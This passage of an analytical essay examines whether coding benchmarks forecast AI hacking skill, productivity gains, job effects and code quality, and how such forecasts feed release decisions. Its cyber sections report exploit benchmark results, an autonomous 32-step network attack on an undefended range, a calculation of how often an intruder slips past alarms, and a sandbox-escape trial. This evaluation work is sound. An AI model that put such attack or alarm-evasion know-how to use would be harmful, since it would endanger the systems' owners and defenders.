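| 2 million | 50% | 47% |
| 4 million | 60% | 49% |

Model A gains ten points each time the token budget doubles, so its 60% score is a poor guide to its maximum. Doubling the budget to eight million tokens might well take it to 70%, and a developer should expect some users to try. Model B has nearly levelled off, so more tokens would probably add little with the scaffold used in the test, but a better scaffold could raise its score. Even if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had levelled off at 33% in the simple scaffold, a better one would still have taken it to 62%.

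## Does skill at coding predict skill at hacking?

Skill at coding predicts skill at hacking only roughly. Models that code better usually hack better too, so rising coding scores are a good reason to expect more hacking ability, but a developer can't tell from them how much more. In early 2026, two Anthropic models released two months apart differed moderately on coding tests, but the earlier one succeeded at one kind of attack less than 1% of the time and the later one succeeded 72% of the time.

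### From Codex to Claude Mythos Preview

When Chen and colleagues introduced Codex in 2021, they concluded from their own tests that it did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware. They expected stronger code models to bring further advances and called for continued study. They thought developers could manage the threat in the near term by limiting each user's requests and monitoring for abuse, but warned that these measures might not keep pace as models improved.

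The forecast got the direction right, but it didn't include a date or a test result that would show the barrier was gone. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* dates the change to autumn 2025, when models, especially Claude, started to become useful to attackers.

The clearest jump in hacking skill came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. Anthropic's latest public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found about 500 zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for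 its security. Understanding AI reports that the model found it in a series of 1,000 runs costing $20,000 in total.

Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, any company that builds an equally good programming model should expect it to be good at hacking too. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, told Axios that other companies would release models with similar abilities in six to 18 months. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's explanation because the company hasn't published the model's training tasks. Those tasks could include ordinary debugging exercises that contain many security flaws, even if no one intended to teach hacking.

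### What Epoch AI's review found

An attacker has to find a flaw and then develop an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the system's owner did not allow. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined the public evidence on both skills.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula that links a model's ability to its score on each benchmark:

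$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α_b = 1, one more unit of ability raises its score to 73%. But for a model three units above the difficulty, one more unit raises the score only from 95% to 98%. Two strong models can therefore get similar scores on an easy benchmark even when their abilities differ a lot.

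That helps explain a dispute from the spring of 2026, when sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. Many of those benchmarks were nearly solved. Some comparisons had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version Anthropic gave its partners in April.

Epoch AI estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the difference between the models is clearer on the hardest individual tests than on the index.

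*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two such tests. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, full control of that component, on 21 of them. No other model reached that level with the same scaffold, though one did so twice with its own scaffold. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but the outside researchers who built the benchmark verified the results.

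Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the 898 known flaws in ExploitGym, each within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that probably only 60 to 70% of the flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires, so Mythos Preview solved roughly 27% of the feasible tasks.

The evidence on finding security flaws is harder to interpret, because models had already nearly solved every suitable public benchmark. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

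Two pieces of evidence suggest that older models were already good at finding security flaws. The security startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But those tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find.

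Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that the main advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Both are useful because a person has to check each report. In tests for *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), four of six leading models caught at least 95% of the flawed functions in C code, but at least 42% of the functions they flagged were harmless. That share would be higher in an ordinary program, where harmless functions far outnumber flawed ones.

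### A by-product of coding, or a separate jump?

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which supports Anthropic's account. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 across fields, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds that a single dimension of general ability dominates the scores.

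These correlations are less useful for a release decision than they look. The fields were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for security. The models also span several years, which raises the correlations because a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything. A developer wants to compare the next model with the last one, and the correlations may be much weaker among models released so close together.

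Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* gives two possible reasons why scores rise together: companies may work on each field separately, or some underlying ability may improve them all. If companies work on each field separately, hacking ability could lag at a company that put no effort into security, whereas a shared underlying ability would raise it anyway.

Strong results on one coding benchmark, SWE-bench, can carry over poorly to hacking. *CyberGym* (2025) describes a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws in real software, where the model reads a description of a flaw and has to write an input that triggers it. Three models that were tuned for SWE-bench and did well on it solved at most 2.0% of these tasks, while the general-purpose Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9%. The tuned models' small size, about 32 billion parameters, may explain part of the gap. More reasoning also helped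 considerably, raising GPT-5's score on a subset of the tasks from 7.7% with minimal reasoning to 22.0% with a lot of it.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a model built for coding had security scores comparable to or below those of other open models. The testers had not tuned the model for attacks, and said a fuller assessment would require this.

This evidence suggests that a coding score alone is a poor predictor of hacking skill. That is consistent with Anthropic's account, which credited reasoning and independence as well as coding. Even a broader rating can miss. Pimpale and colleagues used the same measure of general ability to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and Cybench, a hacking test, and their forecast was much closer on the coding test.

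The two Claude models allow a more direct comparison. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, lists their scores on CyberGym and on SWE-bench Pro, which is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder. Anthropic also gave each model 250 attempts at exploiting Firefox 147. The last column shows how much the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) grew from one model to the next.

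| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Change real software as requested | 53.4% | 77.8% | 3.1 |
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw | 66.6% | 83.1% | 2.5 |
| ExploitGym | Exploit a known flaw | 1.7% | 17.5% | 12 |
| Firefox 147 | Exploit a known flaw | Under 1% | 72% | More than 250 |

Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 about as much at triggering flaws as at ordinary coding, but far more at exploiting them. The Firefox figure makes this improvement look broader than it was, because nearly every success used one of the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws from the test, Mythos Preview mostly made only partial progress. Across both versions of the test, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably.

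A large jump in exploits could still come from general improvement. Suppose an exploit has ten steps that must all work, and a better model raises the chance of success at each step from 50% to 75%. The chance of completing all ten rises more than fiftyfold, from 0.1% to 5.6%. Real steps aren't equally hard, and nobody knew in advance how many of them Opus 4.6 was failing. So the jump is consistent with Anthropic's account, but even someone who accepted that account beforehand couldn't have predicted the 72%.

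In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models have improved more steadily at the 32-step attack on its practice network, or range. In AISI's earlier results, summarised in *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 to 9.8 over about 18 months, with the same limit of 10 million tokens. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, with a limit of 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. Six more steps in two months is faster than the earlier pace, though the comparison is rough because the token limits differ. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts.

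General ability also rose faster than before with Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's own index of general benchmarks, though the size of the change varied a lot with the data and method. Anthropic attributed the gain to research advances made by people. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that the model fits the earlier trend after accounting for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models.

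Epoch AI's security index can reveal a sudden jump in hacking ability, but not whether hacking improves faster than coding over several years, because its scale makes every field rise at the same overall pace as general ability. The Decoder reports that AISI had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks, but did not know whether the latest results marked a new trend or a one-time jump.

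The evidence favours a shared cause, since hacking ability rose along with coding and general ability at more than one company. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that Opus 4.6 had already been a marked step up in February. But no coding score showed the size of the jump in exploits. Anthropic's testers learned of it by trying the model. Futurism's *Myth or Legend?* quotes Graham as saying, "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different." A developer can therefore use coding scores to decide when to run security tests, but must run the tests to know what the model can do. Those tests should include complete exploits, because Mythos Preview's CyberGym score looked like an ordinary improvement.

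### From a practice range to a defended network

AISI estimates that its 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. It concluded from the three successes that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

The range had no defenders watching for an intruder, and it lacked security tools that real networks often have. The model also lost nothing by setting off alarms. On a real network, an alarm can lead someone to cut off the intruder, and an attack with many steps gives the defenders many chances. Suppose each of the 32 steps carries a 5% risk of this. The chance of getting through them all unnoticed is

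$$0.95^{32}\approx 0.19$$

If the model would otherwise finish 30% of its attempts, it would now finish about 6%, or about 1% if the risk per step were 10%. Tests on a cyber range without defenders can't show which figure is more accurate, or whether the model would act more quietly if alarms mattered.

Some of the exploit scores are also limited evidence about defended software, because the tests left out some of the usual protections. Firefox has several layers of protection, and Anthropic's test covered only one, so none of the successful exploits would have let a website take over a user's computer. ExploitGym's main results come from runs with standard protections switched off. Anthropic also describes a separate trial in which outside testers had an early version of Mythos Preview try to break out of a well-configured, fully updated sandbox, and it found no new way to do so. ExploitBench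 is stronger evidence because it left the browser's protections on.

A failure in one of these tests may not last long, however. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other range, which simulates an industrial control system. By mid-May, a newer version had completed it in three of ten attempts and the company network in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Scores on the ranges were also still rising at the 100-million-token limit.

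Attackers can also choose their targets. At a 6% success rate, someone who tried 100 similar networks would expect to break into about six. A score from an undefended range is weak evidence about a bank with a full-time security team, but more direct evidence about the many organisations that have no one watching for intruders. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time response to its future ranges, partly because undefended ranges will soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

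## Can the effects on programmers, jobs and software quality be predicted?

Forecasters have sometimes predicted the direction of these effects, but rarely their size or timing. In 2025, economists and machine-learning experts expected AI tools to cut experienced programmers' working time by more than a third, but a trial found that the programmers took longer with the tools. In 2026, by contrast, close observers underestimated how much progress would speed up, at least at Anthropic.

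### How far faster coding can speed up a programmer

In 2021, Chen and colleagues expected Codex to make programmers somewhat more productive. They thought the gain might be limited because engineers don't write code all day. Engineers also confer with colleagues, write design specifications and upgrade old software. Chen and colleagues gave no number, but Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, turns their argument into one:

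$$\text{speedup}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Here f is the share of working time that goes into coding, and s is the factor by which coding speeds up. The rest of the job, 1 − f, takes as long as before. If coding is 30% of the job and becomes twice as fast, the whole job becomes 1/(0.7 + 0.15) ≈ 1.18 times as fast. Even if coding became instant, the whole job would be only 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70% of the work would remain.

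This calculation assumes the tool helps only with writing code. That was reasonable for Codex, which wrote single functions. But agents also run tests, find bugs and write documentation, so they raise f as well as s. If an agent helps with 70% of the job and makes that part three times as fast, the whole job goes about 1.9 times as fast, and the upper limit on the speedup rises from 1.43 to 3.3.

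Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system with little explanation, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days, and very little of that time would have gone into writing code.

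The formula also leaves out work that the tool creates. Chen and colleagues pointed out that someone has to phrase the request precisely and check the result. They warned that if engineers used Codex to produce more but sloppier code, it could create an illusion of efficiency while moving the effort into review and testing. If this extra work takes up a share r of the original working time, the formula becomes

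$$\text{speedup}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s+r}$$

In the first example, faster coding saves 15% of the working time. If instructing the model and checking its code also take 15%, the gain disappears. If they take 20%, the job takes 5% longer than without the tool.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial METR ran between February and June 2025 to test the effect of AI on real work. In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they already knew well. The projects were more than ten years old on average and had over a million lines of code.

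Before each task, the developer estimated how long it would take with AI and without it. A random draw then decided whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked. Random assignment should have spread easy and hard tasks about evenly between the two groups.

| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
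|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer (interval: 2% to 39% longer) |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% shorter |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. All three groups of forecasters, including the developers, had predicted that AI would save time. Even after doing the work, the developers believed it had taken about 80 minutes.

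Sixteen people are a small sample, and the lower end of the interval is close to no effect. The setting was also hard for the AI tools of the time, because the developers knew these large projects far better than a model could from reading part of the code. The result is therefore poor evidence about beginners or new projects. But it shows that users' impressions can be badly wrong, and much of the later evidence consists of such impressions.

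The trial is also relevant to a later dispute about counting code. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, compared the finished changes of the ten developers who had done tasks both with and without AI allowed. They added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when AI was allowed, so they probably wrote more code even though the tasks took longer.

### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

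METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI can finish in two hours. All ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 18.2 hours with it, a saving of 52%. If the developer leaves out the long task, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

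METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the speedup, though it says the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Elapsed time had also become a poor measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

Each alternative design that METR is considering has a weakness. Randomly assigning each developer to work with or without AI for all their tasks would stop developers from choosing tasks with the assignment in mind, but even fewer would agree to go months without AI. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also prevent this, but those tasks might not resemble the developers' own work.

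Surveys are easier to run. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast, but the median answers for the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can increase more than value because AI also speeds up less useful work. For example, a programmer might build an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but the chart may not have been needed.

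Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. The median respondent estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, although METR had measured a slowdown in that period. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so this doesn't prove the survey wrong, but the trial found the same kind of gap between estimates and measurements.

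### Eight times as much code

The largest figures come from AI companies. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of that code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

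Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and it expects the true effect in March was somewhat below the fourfold estimate too. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

Still, the eightfold increase in code implies that engineers now write a lot of code they would once have considered not worth the time. If every project needed a fixed mix of code and other work, and coding had taken half of everyone's time, then even instant coding would only double the number of projects engineers finished and the amount of code they wrote. An eightfold increase would be impossible unless AI had also greatly sped up the other work.

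Kwa estimated what that extra code is worth with a formula that economists use when people can partly substitute one kind of work for another:

$$U=M^{\beta}$$

U is the multiple by which a researcher's total output grows, M is the multiple by which their code output grows, and β is the share of their time that coding used to take. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, so eight times the code would mean about 2.8 times the research, assuming that AI doesn't help with anything else.

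That assumes the new code is as good as the old. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a rough central estimate from the 2025 trial, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the gain in output about 2.1-fold. Some of the code may also be barely useful. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, and noted that others at METR disagreed.

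Making researchers faster doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa applied a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour counts for slightly more than half of the result. Under this rule, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers becomes a 1.8-fold gain in the pace of research and development. This is how Anthropic's staff could feel several times more productive while the company reported in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace of progress.

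### Measuring results instead of code

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic started from the models the research produced. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks on internal data and about fifteen interviews. They estimated that the pace of progress had about doubled from its March 2024 to October 2025 baseline, but only for tasks with clear specifications.

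METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study, though other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level.

This is better evidence about output than a count of lines, because useless code doesn't improve a model. But it depends on the benchmarks METR used. The figure for Anthropic's index was 1.9-fold, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

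A doubling of overall progress may require a much larger speedup of the people involved. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute, and since compute had not sped up, methods must have improved about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, which brings Cotra's rough estimate of the labour speedup to tenfold.

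Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, which is consistent with Cotra's estimate. But Kwa, who used one step instead of Cotra's three, estimated that the same doubling needed only a 3.5-fold speedup of researchers. The models improved between Kwa's note in July and Cotra's in November, but much of the gap between the estimates comes from assumptions about how labour and computing power combine, which neither tested. The staff reports are also weak support for Cotra's estimate, because developers in the 2025 trial were so wrong about their own speed.

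All these figures describe a company whose staff have early access to its strongest models and a lot of computing power to run them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. An ordinary software company should expect a smaller gain.

### From productivity to jobs

Predicting the effect on jobs requires forecasting demand for software as well as programmers' productivity, and no test of a model measures that demand. If programmers get 1.43 times as much done and the amount of software companies want stays the same, companies need 30% fewer programmers. But if cheaper software leads companies to want 43% more of it, they need as many programmers as before.

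Chen and colleagues thought stronger tools could displace some programmers but could also create new kinds of work, and they noted that the US government expected demand for software developers to grow over the following decade. Anthropic now writes that AI increasingly lets a company produce as much as one with ten times the staff. If that became typical and demand stayed the same, nine in ten of the jobs would disappear. However, nobody has measured a gain of that size across ordinary companies.

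The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges and 12.3% at two-year colleges between fall 2025 and fall 2026. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, and enrolment in health subjects rose by 6.2% at four-year colleges, so students were turning away from computing in particular.

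The 10.4% fall in graduate computing enrolment is harder to interpret, because master's programmes were shrinking generally. Quinn's *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (2026) reports that new full-time enrolment across science, engineering and health had already fallen by about 10% between 2024 and 2025. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions limits on federal graduate loans, the cost of study, and uncertainty about AI in technology fields.

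The Clearinghouse doesn't give a cause for the fall in computing enrolment, and three explanations could each have produced the same figures. AI may have reduced the number of junior jobs, and students may have noticed. Students may have read predictions that AI will replace programmers and avoided the subject, whether or not there were fewer jobs. Or technology companies may have cut hiring for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having hired too many people earlier.

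Employment records could help separate these explanations. A researcher could compare junior and senior programmers at the same companies before and after those companies adopted coding agents, so that a company-wide slump would largely cancel out. Some doubt would remain, because companies often stop hiring beginners first in a downturn.

Enrolment also reflects students' forecasts. Someone who starts a four-year computing degree in fall 2026 will look for work in 2030, so the students who stayed away were predicting a job market several model generations in the future. If they are wrong, employers will have too few new programmers that year, and forecasts about AI will have done more than AI itself to reduce enrolment.

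### Insecure code and bugs

The 2021 warning about insecure code came with an experiment in which Chen and colleagues asked Codex for code that sets up encryption. They collected about 30,000 samples and counted only choices that experts agree are bad. These included RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits, which are easier to break, and ECB, a mode of the AES cipher that leaves patterns visible because it encrypts identical blocks of data identically. Codex models of all sizes often made such choices, and the larger ones were not clearly safer over a tenfold range of sizes.

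Chen and colleagues favoured the explanation that Codex wrote insecure code because it imitated its training data, which included plenty of it. Similarly, when they put subtle bugs into the prompt, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap grew with model size, which suggested that the problem would not go away as models became more capable. They still thought that developers might be able to train future models to write more secure code than the average programmer, but called this far from certain.

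Training has since changed a great deal, because reinforcement learning rewards code that works, not just code that resembles the training data. Many Anthropic staff believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, although they don't all agree. They are judging a model they built, and a program can work well and be easy to read while still having a security flaw that no test covers.

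Records from other companies look less favourable. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from May 2026 on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Faros AI, which analyses how software teams work, collected the data. Individual developers were getting more done, but the time spent reviewing changes, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output.

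The rise in incidents per change is more worrying than the rise in bugs per developer, which could simply reflect each developer shipping more code. More incidents per change means that the average change became riskier. Programmers may have checked their work less carefully, or agents may have let them make larger changes, each with more room for error. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other things that changed at these companies could also have contributed.

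Anthropic has had the same shortage of reviewers, and now has Claude check every proposed change. The company reviewed past incidents on its own website and found that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. That is useful but may not be enough. If each line were as likely as before to contain such a bug, eight times as much code would contain eight times as many bugs, and removing a third would still leave more than five times as many as before.

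These recent figures don't separate security flaws from other bugs, so they can't show whether the 2021 warning still holds. To compare today's models with Codex, researchers would have to give them the same kind of security-sensitive requests and check the resulting code for flaws. They would also have to check code that programmers had reviewed, because the risk to users depends on which flaws reviewers miss.

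### Right about the direction, wrong about the size

Chen and colleagues were best at predicting the direction of effects. They foresaw that programmers' other tasks would limit the gains from code generation and that extra code could shift work to reviewers, and later evidence supports both. They also expected effects on the labour market to grow as models improved, which is still unsettled. They avoided error partly because they gave no sizes or dates for these effects.

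Forecasters who did estimate the size of the effects were far off. The economists in the 2025 trial were off by 58 percentage points, because they predicted a large speedup and the programmers slowed down. A year later, forecasts of the speedup at AI companies were too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

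Both errors could come from treating AI's effect as one number. The 2025 forecasters had seen earlier studies in which AI sped up programmers, but many of those used artificial tasks, whereas the trial tested experts on their own large projects. The speedup at Anthropic came from a different group of people with much better models. A forecast that doesn't specify the workers, tasks and tools can be right about one group and wrong about another.

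Timing has been just as hard to predict. In July 2026, Kwa thought AI might double the overall pace of research and development at Anthropic within about a year. By November, METR's estimate was already close to a doubling.

The median respondent to METR's survey expected AI to multiply the value of their work by 2.5 by March 2027, up from 2 a year earlier. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether they report the gain they predicted, but not whether they achieved it.

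## How does an uncertain forecast become a release decision?

To base a release decision on a forecast, a developer must first decide how much danger is too much and how sure it must be that the model stays below that level. When OpenAI assessed Codex, it graded each hazard by severity and probability and looked up the decision in a table. Developers now rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. With either method, a forecast that is only slightly too low can lead to the wrong decision, so the margin for error matters a lot.

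### How OpenAI graded the hazards of Codex

In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a system could cause harm and decide which of them need action. The technique comes from safety-critical industries, where engineers usually know what their system can do. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) explains that OpenAI began by testing Codex because nobody fully knew what it could do.

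The tests covered skills that programmers need for larger projects. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but did poorly with four or more, even when the request was short. It failed every test of concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once without interfering with each other. It worked best on problems that fit into one function or module, and did poorly at designing programs with several modules. It was far from able to turn the requirements for an aircraft into software.

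These failures were only moderately strong evidence. Changing a single word in the request often changed whether Codex got the answer right, and a human expert had to interpret the results. Codex also did much better on common exercises than on unusual ones, so the conclusion depended partly on which problems the testers thought of.

The team then listed hazards, ranging from insecure code to lost jobs, and graded each one. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic, such as a death) to 4 (minor, with no long-term harm). Probability runs from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and the team used the test results to estimate it. The two grades together give the decision:

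| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Management review |
| 2: critical | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Management review |
| 3: major | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Management review | Management review |
| 4: minor | Management review | Management review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

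"Stop" means halting operations and fixing the problem immediately. "Senior decision" means upper management must accept or reject the risk, and "management review" means the risk is acceptable once managers have reviewed it.

In the last step, the team chose controls for each hazard and graded it again. For example, Codex tended to continue a buggy program with more bugs, which could leave the finished software open to attack. The team graded this hazard 2B, so OpenAI could not have offered the model without addressing it. The controls were security scanning tools, training to block malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits. With these controls, the grade became 2C, a risk upper management could choose to accept.

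### What happens if the grade is wrong

In one of the paper's examples, someone gives Codex a broad description of a safety-critical aerospace or weapons system, and Codex writes part of the software, making it easier for a hostile group to build something that kills people. The team graded this 1E, meaning that the harm would be catastrophic but was improbable. They judged it improbable because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks.

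According to the table, 1E is acceptable with management review. If the team had underestimated the probability by one grade, the true grade would be 1D, and upper management would have to decide. If it had underestimated by two, the true grade would be 1C, and OpenAI would have to stop.

Khlaaf and colleagues took their probability grades from a US military safety standard, which defines "remote" as up to one chance in a thousand and "improbable" (grade E) as less than one in a million. A difference of one grade can therefore mean a large difference in probability, and a few failed requests can't show that a misuse is improbable in this sense. The team acknowledged that they often lacked the data for numerical estimates, and the E was essentially expert judgement about what Codex's failures implied.

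That judgement was reasonable for a model that couldn't keep track of four variables, but it wouldn't be for the agents of 2026, which work on whole software projects for hours. The team had foreseen this and said the way to check that the controls still worked was to test Codex's abilities continuously.

The row's grade after the controls is harder to defend. The team proposed rate limits, which cap a user's requests in a given period, and limits on generating nested and helper functions. It then changed the grade from 1E to 3E, which kept the probability the same but lowered the severity from catastrophic to major, a category for injuries or serious errors that affect a few people.

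A rate limit doesn't justify this. If a weapon needs 400 functions and the limit allows 50 a day, the builder finishes in eight days, or in one day with eight accounts, and the weapon is just as deadly. Rate limits can reduce severity when harm grows with volume, as with mass-produced spam, but here the hazard is a single working system. The limit on helper functions is slightly easier to defend because it might keep users to simpler systems, but a competent programmer could write the connecting code by hand.

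Both controls would normally make the harm less likely, not less severe. But the row already had the lowest probability grade, so lowering the severity grade was the only way to record an improvement in the table.

The regrading didn't change the immediate decision, because 1E and 3E both require management review. But it made the decision look much less sensitive to forecast error. At 1E, OpenAI would have to stop if it had underestimated the probability by two grades, whereas at 3E it would take an underestimate of four grades. However, Khlaaf and colleagues present the row as a simplified illustration and say the size of each control's effect is an open question.

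### The thresholds that developers use now

Leading developers have since replaced most of this grading with capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds, High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for capabilities that could open unprecedented new ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out releasing a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

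The threshold closest to coding in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

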